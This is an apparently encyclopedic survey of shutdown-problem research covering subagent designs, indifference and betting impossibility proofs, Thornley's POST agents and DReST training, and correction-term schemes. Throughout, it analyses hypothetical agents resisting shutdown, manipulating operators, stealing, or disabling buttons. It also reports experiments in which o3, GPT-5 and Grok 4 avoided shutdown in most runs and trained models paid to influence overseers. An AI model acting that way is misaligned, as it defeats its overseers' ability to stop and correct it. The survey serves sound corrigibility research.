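A commenter thought the two subagents might still agree to manipulate the button after a lottery. In the commenter's example, somebody else has entered the AI in the lottery, and a win would bring it lots of paperclips and make it harder to shut down. The example has three equally likely cases: somebody presses the button, nobody presses it, or the AI wins control of it. A win is worth 6 to the working subagent and $-6$ to the shutdown subagent, and the other cases are worth 0 to both.

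The commenter's calculation conditions on the button's state, as the 2015 correction term does. If the AI leaves the button up after a win, the unpressed cases are worth $(0+6)/2=3$ on average to the working subagent, and the pressed case is worth 0 to the shutdown subagent. If it presses the button after a win, the unpressed case is worth 0 to the working subagent and the pressed cases are worth $(0-6)/2=-3$ on average to the shutdown subagent, so both prefer to leave the button up. If the subagents use interventions instead of conditioning, a win still has a probability of one third in each subagent's model, so it contributes 2 for one subagent and $-2$ for the other whatever they plan to do with the button. The commenter agreed that the objection depended on conditioning.

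Wentworth acknowledged that the design probably inherits the usual problems of causal decision theory, which ranks actions only by what they cause. These problems arise when someone predicts the agent's behaviour, for example by simulating a copy of it. Intervening on the real button doesn't change the simulated button. Wentworth suggested also intervening on every simulated button, but didn't work out the details.

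### A subagent for every moment

The two-subagent version allows only one opportunity to press the button. If there were more rounds, the shutdown subagent would be certain of a press in the first round, so it would willingly give up all its influence over what happens if none came. The agent could then commit to pursuing $U_N$ forever if the first round passed without a press, and remove the button later. A commenter raised this problem, and another replied that the basic design was meant for a single press.

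For a button that people can press at any time, Wentworth and Lorell propose one subagent for each moment at which the first press could come. The subagent for time $T$ maximises $U_S$ under the intervention that the button stays up before $T$ and goes down at $T$. Another subagent maximises $U_N$ under the intervention that the button stays up throughout. One subagent loses its bet at each moment that passes without a press, and when someone presses the button, the subagent for that moment takes control.

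These extra subagents could make the agent reluctant to invest. One objection gives an example in which the default yields 0 at every step, while an action called Invest yields $-1$ at the first step and 10 at every later one. People would generally want the agent to invest unless a very early shutdown was likely. But a subagent that is certain the button will be pressed at the second step compares $-1$ followed by shutdown with 0 followed by shutdown, so it vetoes Invest.

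The reply was that these numbers measure $U_N$, which the shutdown subagents don't care about, so they lose nothing if the investment has no effect on how safely the agent can shut down. This answers the objection as stated, but the difficulty returns for investments that leave work unfinished, such as a half-built tower, because a subagent expecting an early press would have to deal with it. The working subagent could offer something in return, perhaps by paying for better emergency brakes on the cranes, but it would need to satisfy every subagent that the investment harms.

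Wentworth and Lorell hope to extend the design from a shutdown button to general instructions, with a subagent for each possible sequence of instructions. A choice of five instructions at each of ten steps would require $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, subagents. A commenter worried that even a small chance of each subagent using its veto would make a veto almost certain. If 1,000 subagents each had an independent 1% chance of vetoing a plan, the plan would survive about four times in 100,000. This is less of a problem for shutdown, because subagents that expect a button press at nearly the same time have nearly the same goals, so their vetoes would tend to coincide. Subagents for very different instructions have less in common, so their vetoes would tend to coincide less.

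### Bets with outsiders

Jessica Taylor, who had found the same problem with her hidden die in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, pointed out that the agent will bet that the button has nothing to do with what people want. Suppose that the operators are equally likely to want a press or not, and that they get their way 99% of the time. An outsider offers a bet: the agent pays 1 if the button ends up as the operators wished, and receives 1.5 if it doesn't. The working subagent thinks that the button will stay up regardless, so it expects the operators to be disappointed half the time. The shutdown subagent thinks the same about a press. If money is useful to both, each expects to gain

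$$0.5\times1.5-0.5\times1=0.25,$$

and neither vetoes the bet. The agent's real expectation is $0.01\times1.5-0.99\times1=-0.975$.

Wentworth replied that this didn't necessarily rule out the proposal, since people should expect a corrigible agent to be inefficient in some ways. But Wentworth wanted to avoid the problem if possible and knew of no argument that this particular inefficiency was necessary. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* does, however, prove that a related conflict between indifference and sensible betting is unavoidable.

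Wentworth's first idea for a fix was to add a third subagent that uses the original world model, without interventions. It would have no preferences about the agent's actions and would only try to make money by betting against the other two subagents. Its bets should pull the agent's overall probabilities back towards the truth. Wentworth didn't know whether adding the third subagent would also give the agent a reason to influence the button.

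The third subagent may have an incentive to prevent a press. If the real chance of a press is 10%, it can sell the shutdown subagent a claim that pays 1 after a press for much more than the fair price of 0.1. It then profits if nobody presses the button. If it can share its winnings, it could pay the other two subagents a small fee to let the agent talk the operators out of pressing. They would accept, since in their models the conversation has no effect on the button.

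An outsider could make the same offer without any third subagent. The agent has no reason of its own to influence the button, but a small fee would give it one. The fee helps under both interventions, and persuading the operators lowers neither subagent's utility unless the designers have written a penalty into $U_N$ or $U_S$. This resembles the chatbot that flatters its users for an unrelated reward, and it lends some support to Wentworth and Lorell's own worry that deals with outsiders might undermine their third claim.

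### Bargaining and threats

The veto rules out actions that are worse than the default for either subagent, but usually leaves many others to choose from. Wentworth and Lorell would give most of the bargaining power to the working subagent, so that people can see how the system behaves when it is mainly pursuing $U_N$. A commenter objected that bargaining power means little when both subagents have a veto, because either could threaten to veto everything until it gets a larger share.

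In the building site example, the payoffs depend heavily on which subagent gives way. If the working subagent can set the terms, it gets about 7.9 and the shutdown subagent gets 5. If the shutdown subagent can set them, it insists on C with probability 5/7 and B with probability 2/7, which gives it about 9.1 and the working subagent 2. If both commit to their threats, the agent takes the default, which gives the working subagent 2 and the shutdown subagent 5, although B would have given them 7 each.

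The commenter considered three remedies. The designers could give the subagents different amounts of computing power, which would make the outcome less predictable. They could make some vetoes work only some of the time, which might undo the veto's protection. Or they could give each subagent false beliefs about the other that make threats look unprofitable. These beliefs might confine vetoes to extreme cases, such as a dangerous successor, but they would be hard to tune, and the subagents might apply them to other agents too. The proposal doesn't include a negotiation procedure that avoids threats.

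Critch and Russell also prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises a weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities, each calculated with that party's own beliefs. If the subagents' bargaining does go well, the agent therefore maximises the do-weighted objective from the previous section, with $q$ set by bargaining instead of by the designers. This means it also ignores warnings that a press is coming.

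This also helps with the objection that the combined agent violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom requires that if an agent prefers one option to another, it still prefers the first when both are mixed in the same proportion with some third option, so a lottery can't be better than both of its prizes. A commenter argued that the combined agent should rather have the button's state left to chance than have it certain either way, since certainty would leave one subagent with nothing.

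Wentworth replied that this was not obvious, because the subagents would be negotiating over many things besides the lottery, and one might accept certainty in exchange for something else. If the argument of *Why Not Subagents?* applies here, the two should end up acting as a single expected utility maximiser whose "probability" of a press mostly reflects their relative bargaining power. That argument assumed that the subagents share beliefs, but Critch and Russell's result covers subagents that disagree. Their result supports Wentworth's reply for a single bargain that fixes $q$ in advance. If the subagents bargain again whenever their options change, $q$ may change too, and their choices over time need not fit any one utility function.

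### What the proposal leaves open

The agent's behavior depends heavily on the choice of default. The obvious default, doing nothing, may be effectively the same as being shut down. If the default on the building site were worth 10 under $U_S$, the shutdown subagent would veto both A and B, and the agent would never build anything. Doing nothing can also be unsafe, for example when a crane is holding a load. One commenter thought that choosing a good default was almost certainly as hard as the original problem.

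Another commenter suggested adding an option in which the agent does nothing and the shutdown subagent gets an extra reward of 1. This would give the subagents something to trade. If working lowered $U_S$ by 1, the agent could work half the time and take this option the other half, and the shutdown subagent would do no worse than under the default. But the designers would again have to choose the size of a reward for idleness, and if it were too small, the agent would be idle most of the time.

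Wentworth and Lorell don't try to make the agent look after the button or its operators. If some useful action happens to kill the operators, neither subagent objects unless $U_N$ or $U_S$ already counts the harm. Carey and Everitt set a higher standard: an agent solves their version of the shutdown problem only if the human's expected utility is at least zero. A commenter imagined the subagents locking the button in a guarded vault to protect their bet, with sensors all around and no people allowed in. Nobody could then press it, although neither subagent had wanted to prevent a press. (The subagents do have an interest in the signal that reports the button's position, because it decides which of them takes control.)

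The proposal also assumes that the subagents keep to the negotiation. Before the button's state is known, each would gain by removing the other's veto, and a commenter suggested that they might try to destroy each other. A subagent that became much more capable than its partner might succeed, or it might act on the outside world without its partner's agreement. Wentworth and Lorell list this as an unsolved problem. Another commenter asked why the design needs subagents, when a single planner could check that each action beats the default under both interventions. This would avoid fights and threats between subagents, but the planner would still need a rule for choosing among the actions that pass.

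## Why indifference to shutdown conflicts with sensible betting

The businessperson who bet on a blocked signal and the outsider who bet on the operators' wishes both profited because the agent planned with the wrong probabilities for its shutdown button. The impossibility proof mentioned above shows that any agent indifferent to the button is open to some bet of this kind, unless its preferences are circular.

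### Two conditions that cannot both hold

The condition on betting, sane pure bets, covers choices between actions that make a press equally likely. The agent should take whichever has the higher expected utility, so it prefers $A$ to $B$ if

$$P(\text{press}\mid A)=P(\text{press}\mid B)\quad\text{and}\quad E[U\mid A]>E[U\mid B].$$

The condition on the button, weak indifference, applies even when one action makes a press more likely than the other. The agent prefers $A$ to $B$ if $A$ does better given a press and also does better given no press:

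$$E[U\mid A,\text{press}]>E[U\mid B,\text{press}]\quad\text{and}\quad E[U\mid A,\text{no press}]>E[U\mid B,\text{no press}].$$

An agent that chose $B$ here would be accepting a worse result either way in order to change the chance of a press.

The proof replaces the shutdown button with a war between Northland and Southland. Exactly one country will win, and the agent is supposed to be indifferent to which. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either country. The courier is a pacifist who urges the king he visits to surrender, which cuts that country's chance of winning to 10%. He also charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he is visiting.

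| Action | Chance that Northland wins | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN: go north, bet on Northland | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| NS: go north, bet on Southland | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| SS: go south, bet on Southland | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| SN: go south, bet on Northland | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

NN and NS give Northland the same chance, so by sane pure bets the agent prefers NS, which is worth 0.8 against 0.1. But SS is worth more than NS whoever wins (0 against −0.1 in one case and 1 against 0.9 in the other), so by weak indifference the agent prefers SS to NS. Sane pure bets then favours SN over SS, and weak indifference favours NN over SN. The agent's preferences therefore form a cycle, in which it prefers NN to SN, SN to SS, SS to NS and NS to NN. Such a cycle exists for any utility function that gives different values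 to at least two outcomes.

A commenter pointed out that the agent could toss a coin between NS and SN, which earns 0.8 and leaves each country with an even chance. That is reasonable if all four actions are available, but an agent would still have circular preferences if it were offered the options two at a time.

A milder condition leads to weak indifference, which may itself look too strong. The condition is that the agent has no preference between actions that are equally good given a press and equally good given no press. If $A$ beats $B$ in both cases, let $C$ be an action with $A$'s value in each case and $B$'s chance of a press. The agent prefers $C$ to $B$ by sane pure bets and has no preference between $A$ and $C$ by the milder condition, so it prefers $A$ to $B$. Such a $C$ may not always be available, so the argument needs the agent to have preferences about actions it can't take.

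### What the earlier designs give up

An ordinary expected utility maximiser with a fixed payoff for shutdown satisfies sane pure bets. It picks NS or SN and earns 0.8, but it pays 0.1 to do so, since betting on Southland would be cheaper if the courier went south. If a shutdown button replaces the war, the same agent gives up some utility to disable the button or cause it to be pressed.

The 2015 correction term satisfies weak indifference but not sane pure bets. If a Northland victory stands for no press, the agent considers only the cases where Northland wins. It therefore picks NN, sending a pacifist to Northland and betting on Northland, because NN scores 1 in those cases, but its actual expected score is 0.1. In another example, the bet is in a sealed container that nobody opens until long after the button has stopped mattering. The agent would accept a bet that creates one paperclip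 if nobody pressed the button and destroys a million if somebody did, however likely the press.

An agent that intervenes on the button and weights each case by one half averages the two utility columns. NN and SS then score 0.5 while NS and SN score 0.4, so this agent also saves the courier's fee and makes a bet that will probably lose. Two subagents that bargain well maximise the same kind of sum. They satisfy weak indifference with interventions in place of conditioning, and the asteroid example showed that the two can give different results. Weight translation gives up indifference in exchange for sensible betting. If $U_N$ and $U_S$ both valued only money, an agent with translated weights would be an ordinary money maximiser, so it would bet sensibly but would also pay to change who wins.

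The paper containing the proof recommends looking for designs that break one condition in limited ways and with a known loss. An agent that gives a press a weight $q$ above zero will risk at most $(1-q)/q$ to win 1 if nobody presses, which is 99 when $q$ is 0.01. At $q=0$, as in the 2015 formula, there is no limit. But the limit applies to each bet separately, so somebody could raise the total at risk by offering the same bet repeatedly.

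### Whether sane pure bets is worth having

Sane pure bets applies to any two actions that make a press equally likely, whatever the reason, so it covers much more than bets. A commenter imagined an AI using nanomedicine to raise human intelligence. The AI can run careful studies and win people's cooperation before each larger trial, or it can release a virus that raises intelligence and also makes everybody love the AI and never want to shut it down. The chance of a press is close to zero either way. Sane pure bets favours the virus because it gets results sooner, with nobody's doubts to slow it down.

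The commenter concluded that the condition is undesirable and that a solution needs something like counterfactuals. The example does show that two actions can be equally likely to lead to a press without being equally respectful of the people at the button. But dropping the condition doesn't protect those people. The 2015 agent already violates the condition and would still release the virus, because the virus scores higher when the button isn't pressed. An agent that intervenes on the button might do the same, since the treatment still spreads faster under $do(\text{no press})$. As with the flattering chatbot, removing the incentive to influence the button leaves other reasons to manipulate people.

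Another commenter wanted an agent that cares only about what happens while it is switched on, and saw no need for it to plan for its own benefit after its shutdown button is pressed. The proof's author replied that such an agent would risk a million dollars to win one cent by betting that nobody will press the button. If someone did press it, the operators would lose that money too.

### Three theorems about preferences

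Thornley's 2024 theorems approach the conflict without assuming a utility function over whole outcomes. One of them links preferences to behaviour. An agent that would rather the button stayed unpressed tries to prevent a press, and an agent that would rather somebody pressed it tries to cause one. The theorem covers situations in which interfering changes only the chance of a press and costs nothing. It assumes that the agent

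- has transitive preferences that don't depend on which other options are available,
- thinks at least one step ahead,
- has no objection to interfering with the button as such,
- doesn't care about moving probability between outcomes that it ranks equally, and
- prefers a better chance of whatever it prefers.

The theorem behind the 36 pairings of short and long runs explains why agents usually have such a preference. Besides transitivity and independence from other options, it assumes completeness, meaning that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. If a short run and a long run are tied, one extra discovery in either breaks the tie.

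The theorem about patience makes the same assumptions, and also assumes that the agent cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when the shutdown button is pressed. Suppose that a fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and that an idle step before shutdown makes no difference to it. It will then give up 50 facts at the first step if that prevents a shutdown at the second and lets it find 101.

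A designer can escape these results only by building an agent that violates at least one assumption. The obvious way to do this is to train the agent to dislike interfering with its button. Thornley doubts this would be enough, because the agent might learn to avoid only the methods of interference that came up in training, or might interfere anyway when it sees an unusually good opportunity. Armstrong's correction term makes the agent's preferences depend on the available options. Impatient agents would have less reason to interfere, but they would also be less useful.

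### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, drops completeness. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent up to shutdown, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Thornley wants agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. For example, an agent might prefer five paperclips to four in a short life, and five to four in a long life, but have no preference between any short life and any long one.

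"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always picks the first, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. A customer might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No single number for each flavour could represent this pattern. The customer would presumably choose pistachio if the mint had raisins in it, whereas no improvement or worsening, however large, would make a POST agent prefer one trajectory length to another.

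Thornley argues that this would not make the agent choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because a competent agent in the real world never regards a length as impossible. Early shutdown might have a 1% chance if the agent resists and a 99% chance if it doesn't, but the same lengths are possible either way, so the agent compares the two options length by length.

The argument also needs an assumption about competence. If a wheel picks the flavour of a customer's free ice cream, and the customer has no preference among the flavours, the customer won't pay the seller to bias the wheel. Likewise, an agent with no preference between different lengths of its life won't use resources to make some lengths more likely. Thornley calls this Neutrality. It is weak indifference applied to the length of the agent's life instead of the button press. If resisting shutdown always uses resources that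 the agent could have put toward its goals, a neutral agent never resists.

Neutrality alone says nothing about options that do better at some lengths and worse at others, such as long-term investments. A stronger condition, Neutrality+, settles these cases. Let $X_l$ be option $X$ given a life of length $l$, and let $u_l$ be the agent's utility function for lives of that length. The agent picks $X$ over $Y$ if

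$$\sum_l u_l(X_l)>\sum_l u_l(Y_l).$$

The objective doesn't include the real probabilities of a short or long life. The designers set the relative scales of the utility functions for the two lengths through training. If an extra dollar in a short life counts as much as an extra 50 cents in a long one, the agent acts as though a short life were half as likely as a long one. It behaves like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down, although its beliefs may be accurate.

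### Comparing Neutrality+ with a fixed weight

Thornley describes a misaligned agent that cares only about paperclips. It can spend its first step making a paperclip, in which case it will probably be shut down early, or resisting shutdown, which makes early shutdown unlikely. If it isn't shut down early, it makes two more paperclips either way.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 0.9 | 0.1 |
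| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if it comes late | 3 | 2 |
| Real expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Neutrality+ score, equal scales | 4 | 2 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown, while the neutral agent allows it because it gets one more paperclip at either length than by resisting. An agent that puts weight $q$ on early shutdown and counts paperclips in both cases also allows it. Allowing scores $q+3(1-q)$ and resisting scores $2(1-q)$, so allowing scores 1 more at every $q$.

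Suppose one action earns a dollar now and nothing later, and another earns nothing now and three dollars at the next step if the agent is still running. With equal scales, the totals across the short and long lives are 2 and 3, so the agent invests. The designers could make it stop investing by counting a short life more than twice as much as a long one, just as an agent with a fixed weight would stop once $q$ passed two thirds. Thornley counts this control as an advantage over Armstrong's designs, whose agents act as though shutdown will never come and so invest even when it is almost certain to come before the payoff.

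The two objectives differ when the length of the agent's life carries information. Neutrality+ conditions on that length, so it can give the agent a reason to change what the length is evidence of. In an example Thornley adapts from the 2015 paper, an agent sees a coin toss at the first step and has earned 2 dollars by the end of the second, however the coin lands. After heads, it earns nothing more. After tails, it has an 80% chance of early shutdown and earns 3 more dollars if it survives. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that cuts the chance of early shutdown after tails to 20%.

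Given early shutdown, the agent has 2 dollars with or without the robot. Given a long life, it expects

$$\frac{0.5\times2+0.1\times5}{0.6}=2.5\quad\text{without the robot, and}\quad\frac{0.5\times2+0.4\times5}{0.9}\approx3.33\quad\text{with it.}$$

The robot makes tails a larger share of the long lives, so the agent builds it if it is free. With equal scales, the agent would pay up to about 42 cents for it. If the agent instead intervened on the length of its life, the coin would stay fair and a long life would be worth $0.5\times2+0.5\times5=3.5$ with or without the robot, so the agent would have no reason to build one at any price.

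Thornley expects this problem to be small in practice. The agent must commit before the news arrives, because once the coin has landed tails it goes back to allowing shutdown. Committing takes resources, and a neutral agent uses the method that takes the fewest, which people can probably see. If it does commit in secret, the most profitable plan is usually to shut down at once unless the news is extremely good, which is fairly harmless. This seems reasonable for robots that take a dollar's worth of work to build. But a software agent may be able to schedule a script with almost no effort, and it isn't obvious that the script requiring the least effort would also be the most visible.

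Incomplete preferences don't avoid the impossibility proof either. Thornley notes that a Neutrality+ agent has complete preferences over its options once every option includes the same possible lengths. Since the agent satisfies weak indifference, it must sometimes bet badly. With equal scales, it would accept a bet that loses $1 if shutdown comes early and wins $2 if it comes late, even when early shutdown is 99% likely and the bet loses 97 cents on average.

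### Training neutral agents

POST has a practical advantage over most of the designs so far, which specify a utility function but not how to get a machine to adopt it. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) trained simple agents to satisfy POST in a small grid. The agent collects coins for four steps, or for eight if it enters a square that delays shutdown. The most valuable coin it can reach is worth 2 in a four-step run and 3 in an eight-step run.

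The agent plays the same grid many times in a row, and its reward falls if it keeps choosing the same length. For a coin of value $c$ in round $i$, the reward is

$$\lambda^{\,N-(i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m},$$

where $N$ counts the earlier rounds in which it chose this length, $k$ is the number of available lengths, $m$ is the most it could collect at this length, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Take $\lambda=0.9$ and two lengths. An agent that chose the long run in its first two rounds multiplies its third reward by 0.9 if it does so again, and by $1/0.9$, or about 1.11, if it switches. It can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length equally often at random and then collect as much as possible. They call the reward DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories.

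In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks. They trained the networks with PPO and A2C, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and tested them on 200 held-out grids. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice descriptions of similar grids. Both papers measure neutrality by how randomly the agent chooses between lengths, with a score of 1 for an even split between two lengths and 0 for a fixed choice. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those obtainable at the length it chose.

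| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, one grid | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| PPO, new grids | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| A2C, new grids | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, new prompts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Cullen and colleagues were surprised by the higher usefulness of the PPO and A2C agents. The agents with the ordinary reward did better on the training grids, so the random choices may have kept the DReST agents from memorising those grids. Designers don't need to know $m$ exactly. When Thornley and colleagues left $m$ out in a separate grid and made one coin up to ten times more or less valuable than the other, neutrality stayed above 0.5, which corresponds to a split of about 89 to 11.

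These tests measure whether agents satisfy POST, but the safety argument depends on the further step from POST to Neutrality. Cullen and colleagues tested Neutrality more directly with 100 prompts in which the language model could influence a human overseer. Influencing the overseer gave a higher expected reward overall, but leaving the overseer alone gave more at each length. The model trained with the ordinary reward chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time, and the DReST model did so 47% of the time. The DReST model did better, but a neutral agent would never choose that option, and 47% is about the rate expected from a model that had learned to choose randomly between two answers.

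A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* uses two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and lets them pay to influence when shutdown happens. It reports that Qwen paid with an average probability of 0.62 before training and 0.30 afterwards, while Llama's average fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts for each model. After training, this was true of 1% of prompts for Qwen and none for Llama. This is better evidence for Neutrality, because the models now lean towards not paying on almost every prompt. However, they still pay about a quarter of the time, and real operators would want that figure much closer to zero.

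### Reckless agents

A neutral agent doesn't resist shutdown, but it also doesn't avoid behavior that would get it shut down. Thornley gives the example of an agent that makes money for its user. Working honestly earns 1 dollar now, and stealing earns 2. If the agent is still running at the next step, it earns another 100. The chance that it is still running is 99% if it works honestly and 1% if it steals.

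Working is worth $1+0.99\times100=100$ dollars on average, and stealing is worth $2+0.01\times100=3$. The neutral agent still steals, because stealing leaves it with one more dollar than working whether shutdown comes early or late. It gives no weight to the fact that stealing lowers its chance of avoiding early shutdown from 99% to 1%.

Thornley replies that any imperfectly aligned agent will sometimes do things people dislike, and that this one at least lets them shut it down. They can then retrain it to care about not stealing, and repeat the process until it behaves well. Only POST would have to be right on the first attempt. This reply is strong for small thefts but weaker for irreversible actions, because the agent has no reason to start with small thefts and the threat of shutdown doesn't deter it.

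The same trait can help the operators. In another of Thornley's examples, the agent can build a shutdown-resisting robot secretly for a dollar, or openly for 50 cents with a 99% chance that people shut the agent down immediately. It builds the robot openly, because that saves 50 cents if it isn't shut down. A neutral agent doing ordinary work would accept the same 99% chance of immediate shutdown for the same saving.

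A neutral agent may also treat its own survival as evidence. Suppose the paperclip agent thinks that surviving after resisting would mean it is very powerful, and so would make 10 paperclips in the longer life instead of 2. Resisting then scores 10, while allowing shutdown scores 4. Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. If that raises the expected number of paperclips to 11, the agent makes only a token effort, which might raise its chance of survival from 10% to 10.01%. He adds that surviving without any resistance would also be a good sign, since it suggests that people will let the agent carry on. These replies depend on what the agent infers from its survival. An agent that evaluated outcomes by intervening on shutdown, instead of conditioning on it, would draw no such inference.

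An agent can resist shutdown by accident, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that was the most convenient site. Thornley proposes having several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

Neutral agents can still protect themselves from accidents. Thornley defines shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, so an accident doesn't count as shutdown. For example, a litter-collecting robot might be due to receive the signal at step five whatever it does. If it crosses a busy road now, it has a 50% chance of four useful steps and a 50% chance of none, for an average of two. If it waits one step, it gets three for certain, so it waits.

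### Whether the price is worth paying

Thorstad compares a POST agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they will have more money if they don't pay their taxes, so they shouldn't pay. This reasoning leaves out the fact that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case where a shady character asks a driver for 10 dollars to "protect" a parked car. He accepts that the reasoning fails for the driver, who prefers paying and having an intact windscreen to not paying and having a broken one. The POST agent has no corresponding preference for a longer life, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

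This answers the charge of irrationality, but the user may well want the longer life. In the simple grid, an agent that always delays shutdown collects 3 each time, while one that delays it half the time averages 2.5. If the distant coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51, and both agents would still count as fully useful. Thorstad observes that designers can make this loss as large as they like by increasing the value of the distant coin. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday meaning. They rely on Thornley's argument that deployed agents would compare lotteries under Neutrality+ and not choose lengths at random, and they plan to test this. The argument removes the random choice between lengths. But the agent that gives up 97 dollars on average by stealing is already following Neutrality+, so a version of Thorstad's objection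 survives.

Whether this is an acceptable drawback depends on how hard it would be to get safe shutdown by other means. Thorstad accepts the mathematics of the 2024 theorems but questions whether they show that it would be hard to stop an agent on the verge of causing a catastrophe. He gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog prefers to eat it, but when told to drop it, prefers to obey. An artificial agent might similarly prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop. The request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would no longer be indifferent about whether to interfere with the button.

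Thornley had argued that people couldn't rely on training to instill such an aversion. Thorstad replies that they would need to train for it specifically only if the agent were already inclined to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop, which needs its own argument. He makes a similar complaint about a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, so that training doesn't constrain what it does in new situations. Thorstad thinks this describes current models poorly, since they do apply what they learned to unfamiliar cases.

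As evidence from real models, he cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over everything else cut its rate to 2%. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting entirely when the instructions also explained how to let the shutdown happen.

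Thorstad reads most of this as evidence against widespread resistance, and notes that no catastrophe was at stake in the task. That is a fair reading for models that resist because they misunderstand which instruction takes priority. Thornley offers POST as a third line of defence for agents that a clearer prompt wouldn't help, because they understand the request but their training has failed to make them care about it.

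## Whether the agent keeps its successors and its button working

Even if an agent leaves its shutdown button alone, machines it has built may keep running after it shuts down. The fourth of the 2015 desiderata addresses such machines, and Soares and colleagues prove that their own correction term does not satisfy it.

### Full compensation removes the incentive

In their example, an agent is starting a construction project and will write the software that controls all the heavy machinery. It could write software that safely halts the machinery when someone presses the shutdown button, but this would take a little extra time. Suppose normal operation is worth 99.99 with this software and 100 with software that ignores the button. If someone presses the button, $U_S$ is 30 if the machinery halts and −1000 if it keeps moving.

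| | Software obeys the button | Software ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| $U_N$ without a press | 99.99 | 100 |
| $U_S$ after a press | 30 | −1000 |
| Correction term | 69.99 | 1100 |
| Total after a press | 99.99 | 100 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button. This lowers $U_S$ by 1030, but the correction term offsets the whole loss and adds the 0.01 gained by saving time. By Theorem 6, the agent prefers whichever action gives more $U_N$ in the cases where the button is not pressed, however small the gain and however large the loss in $U_S$. The same holds when it rewrites its own code or starts new processes.

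Subtracting the expected $U_S$ means the agent neither loses from a terrible shutdown payoff nor gains from a generous one. Soares and colleagues think this indifference is harder to fix than managing the news, since compensation is central to the method. It also follows from requiring the agent to act exactly like a $U_N$-maximiser until someone presses the button, because a $U_N$-maximiser would also take the extra 0.01. The designers therefore have to decide how much $U_N$ the agent should give up to stay stoppable. An unlimited amount is a bad answer, because the agent might then spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

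A do-weighted objective with $q$ above 0 makes the agent willing to spend resources on obedient software, because nothing compensates it for a low $U_S$. The shutdown subagent's veto and a recursive extension of Rubi Hudson's method, which the next section describes, serve the same purpose.

### Compensating slightly less

Armstrong studies what happens if the compensation is incomplete. His agent pursues a reward function $R$ until a set time and a different one, $R'$, afterwards. At the switch it receives

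$$V^*(R)-(1-\varepsilon)\,V(R'),$$

where $V^*(R)$ is the most $R$ it could still have earned and $V(R')$ is the amount of $R'$ it now expects. Before the switch, the agent therefore plans to earn as much $R$ as possible over the whole run, plus $\varepsilon$ times the $R'$ it will earn later.

If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the agent behaves exactly like an $R$-maximiser until the switch. It would also accept deleting itself and handing control to a subagent that maximises $R$ forever, even though this dismantles the switch. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, the agent must choose the plan that is better for $R'$ when two plans are equally good for $R$, and this protects the switch. If $\varepsilon$ is negative, it would choose the plan that is worse for $R'$.

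However, a positive $\varepsilon$ can distort the agent's behaviour before the switch. Armstrong shows this with two possible first actions, $a$ and $b$. Action $a$ earns $\varepsilon/2$ under $R$ and nothing under $R'$, while $b$ earns nothing under $R$ and 1 under $R'$. An $R$-maximiser picks $a$, but this agent values $a$ at $\varepsilon/2$ and $b$ at $\varepsilon\times1=\varepsilon$, so it picks $b$.

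For any particular pair of reward functions, a small enough $\varepsilon$ leaves the agent's behaviour before a press optimal for $R$, but it may be too small to make the agent keep the button working. In the construction example, obedient software lowers $U_N$ by 0.01 and prevents a loss of 1030 in $U_S$, so the agent writes it only if $\varepsilon$ is above $0.01/1030$, or about 0.00001. Below that, the agent's behaviour before a press is optimal for $U_N$, but the machinery ignores the button. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough that the agent never gives up any $U_N$, then $U_S$ affects only its choice between options with equal $U_N$.

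A shutdown button adds another difficulty because the agent may be able to influence whether the switch happens. The uncompensated share then gives it a reason to cause or prevent a press. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and $U_S$ is 30 after a safe shutdown, a press is worth an extra 0.03 in utility, and the agent will give up almost that much to cause one. If $U_S$ is negative, the agent has a reason to prevent a press.

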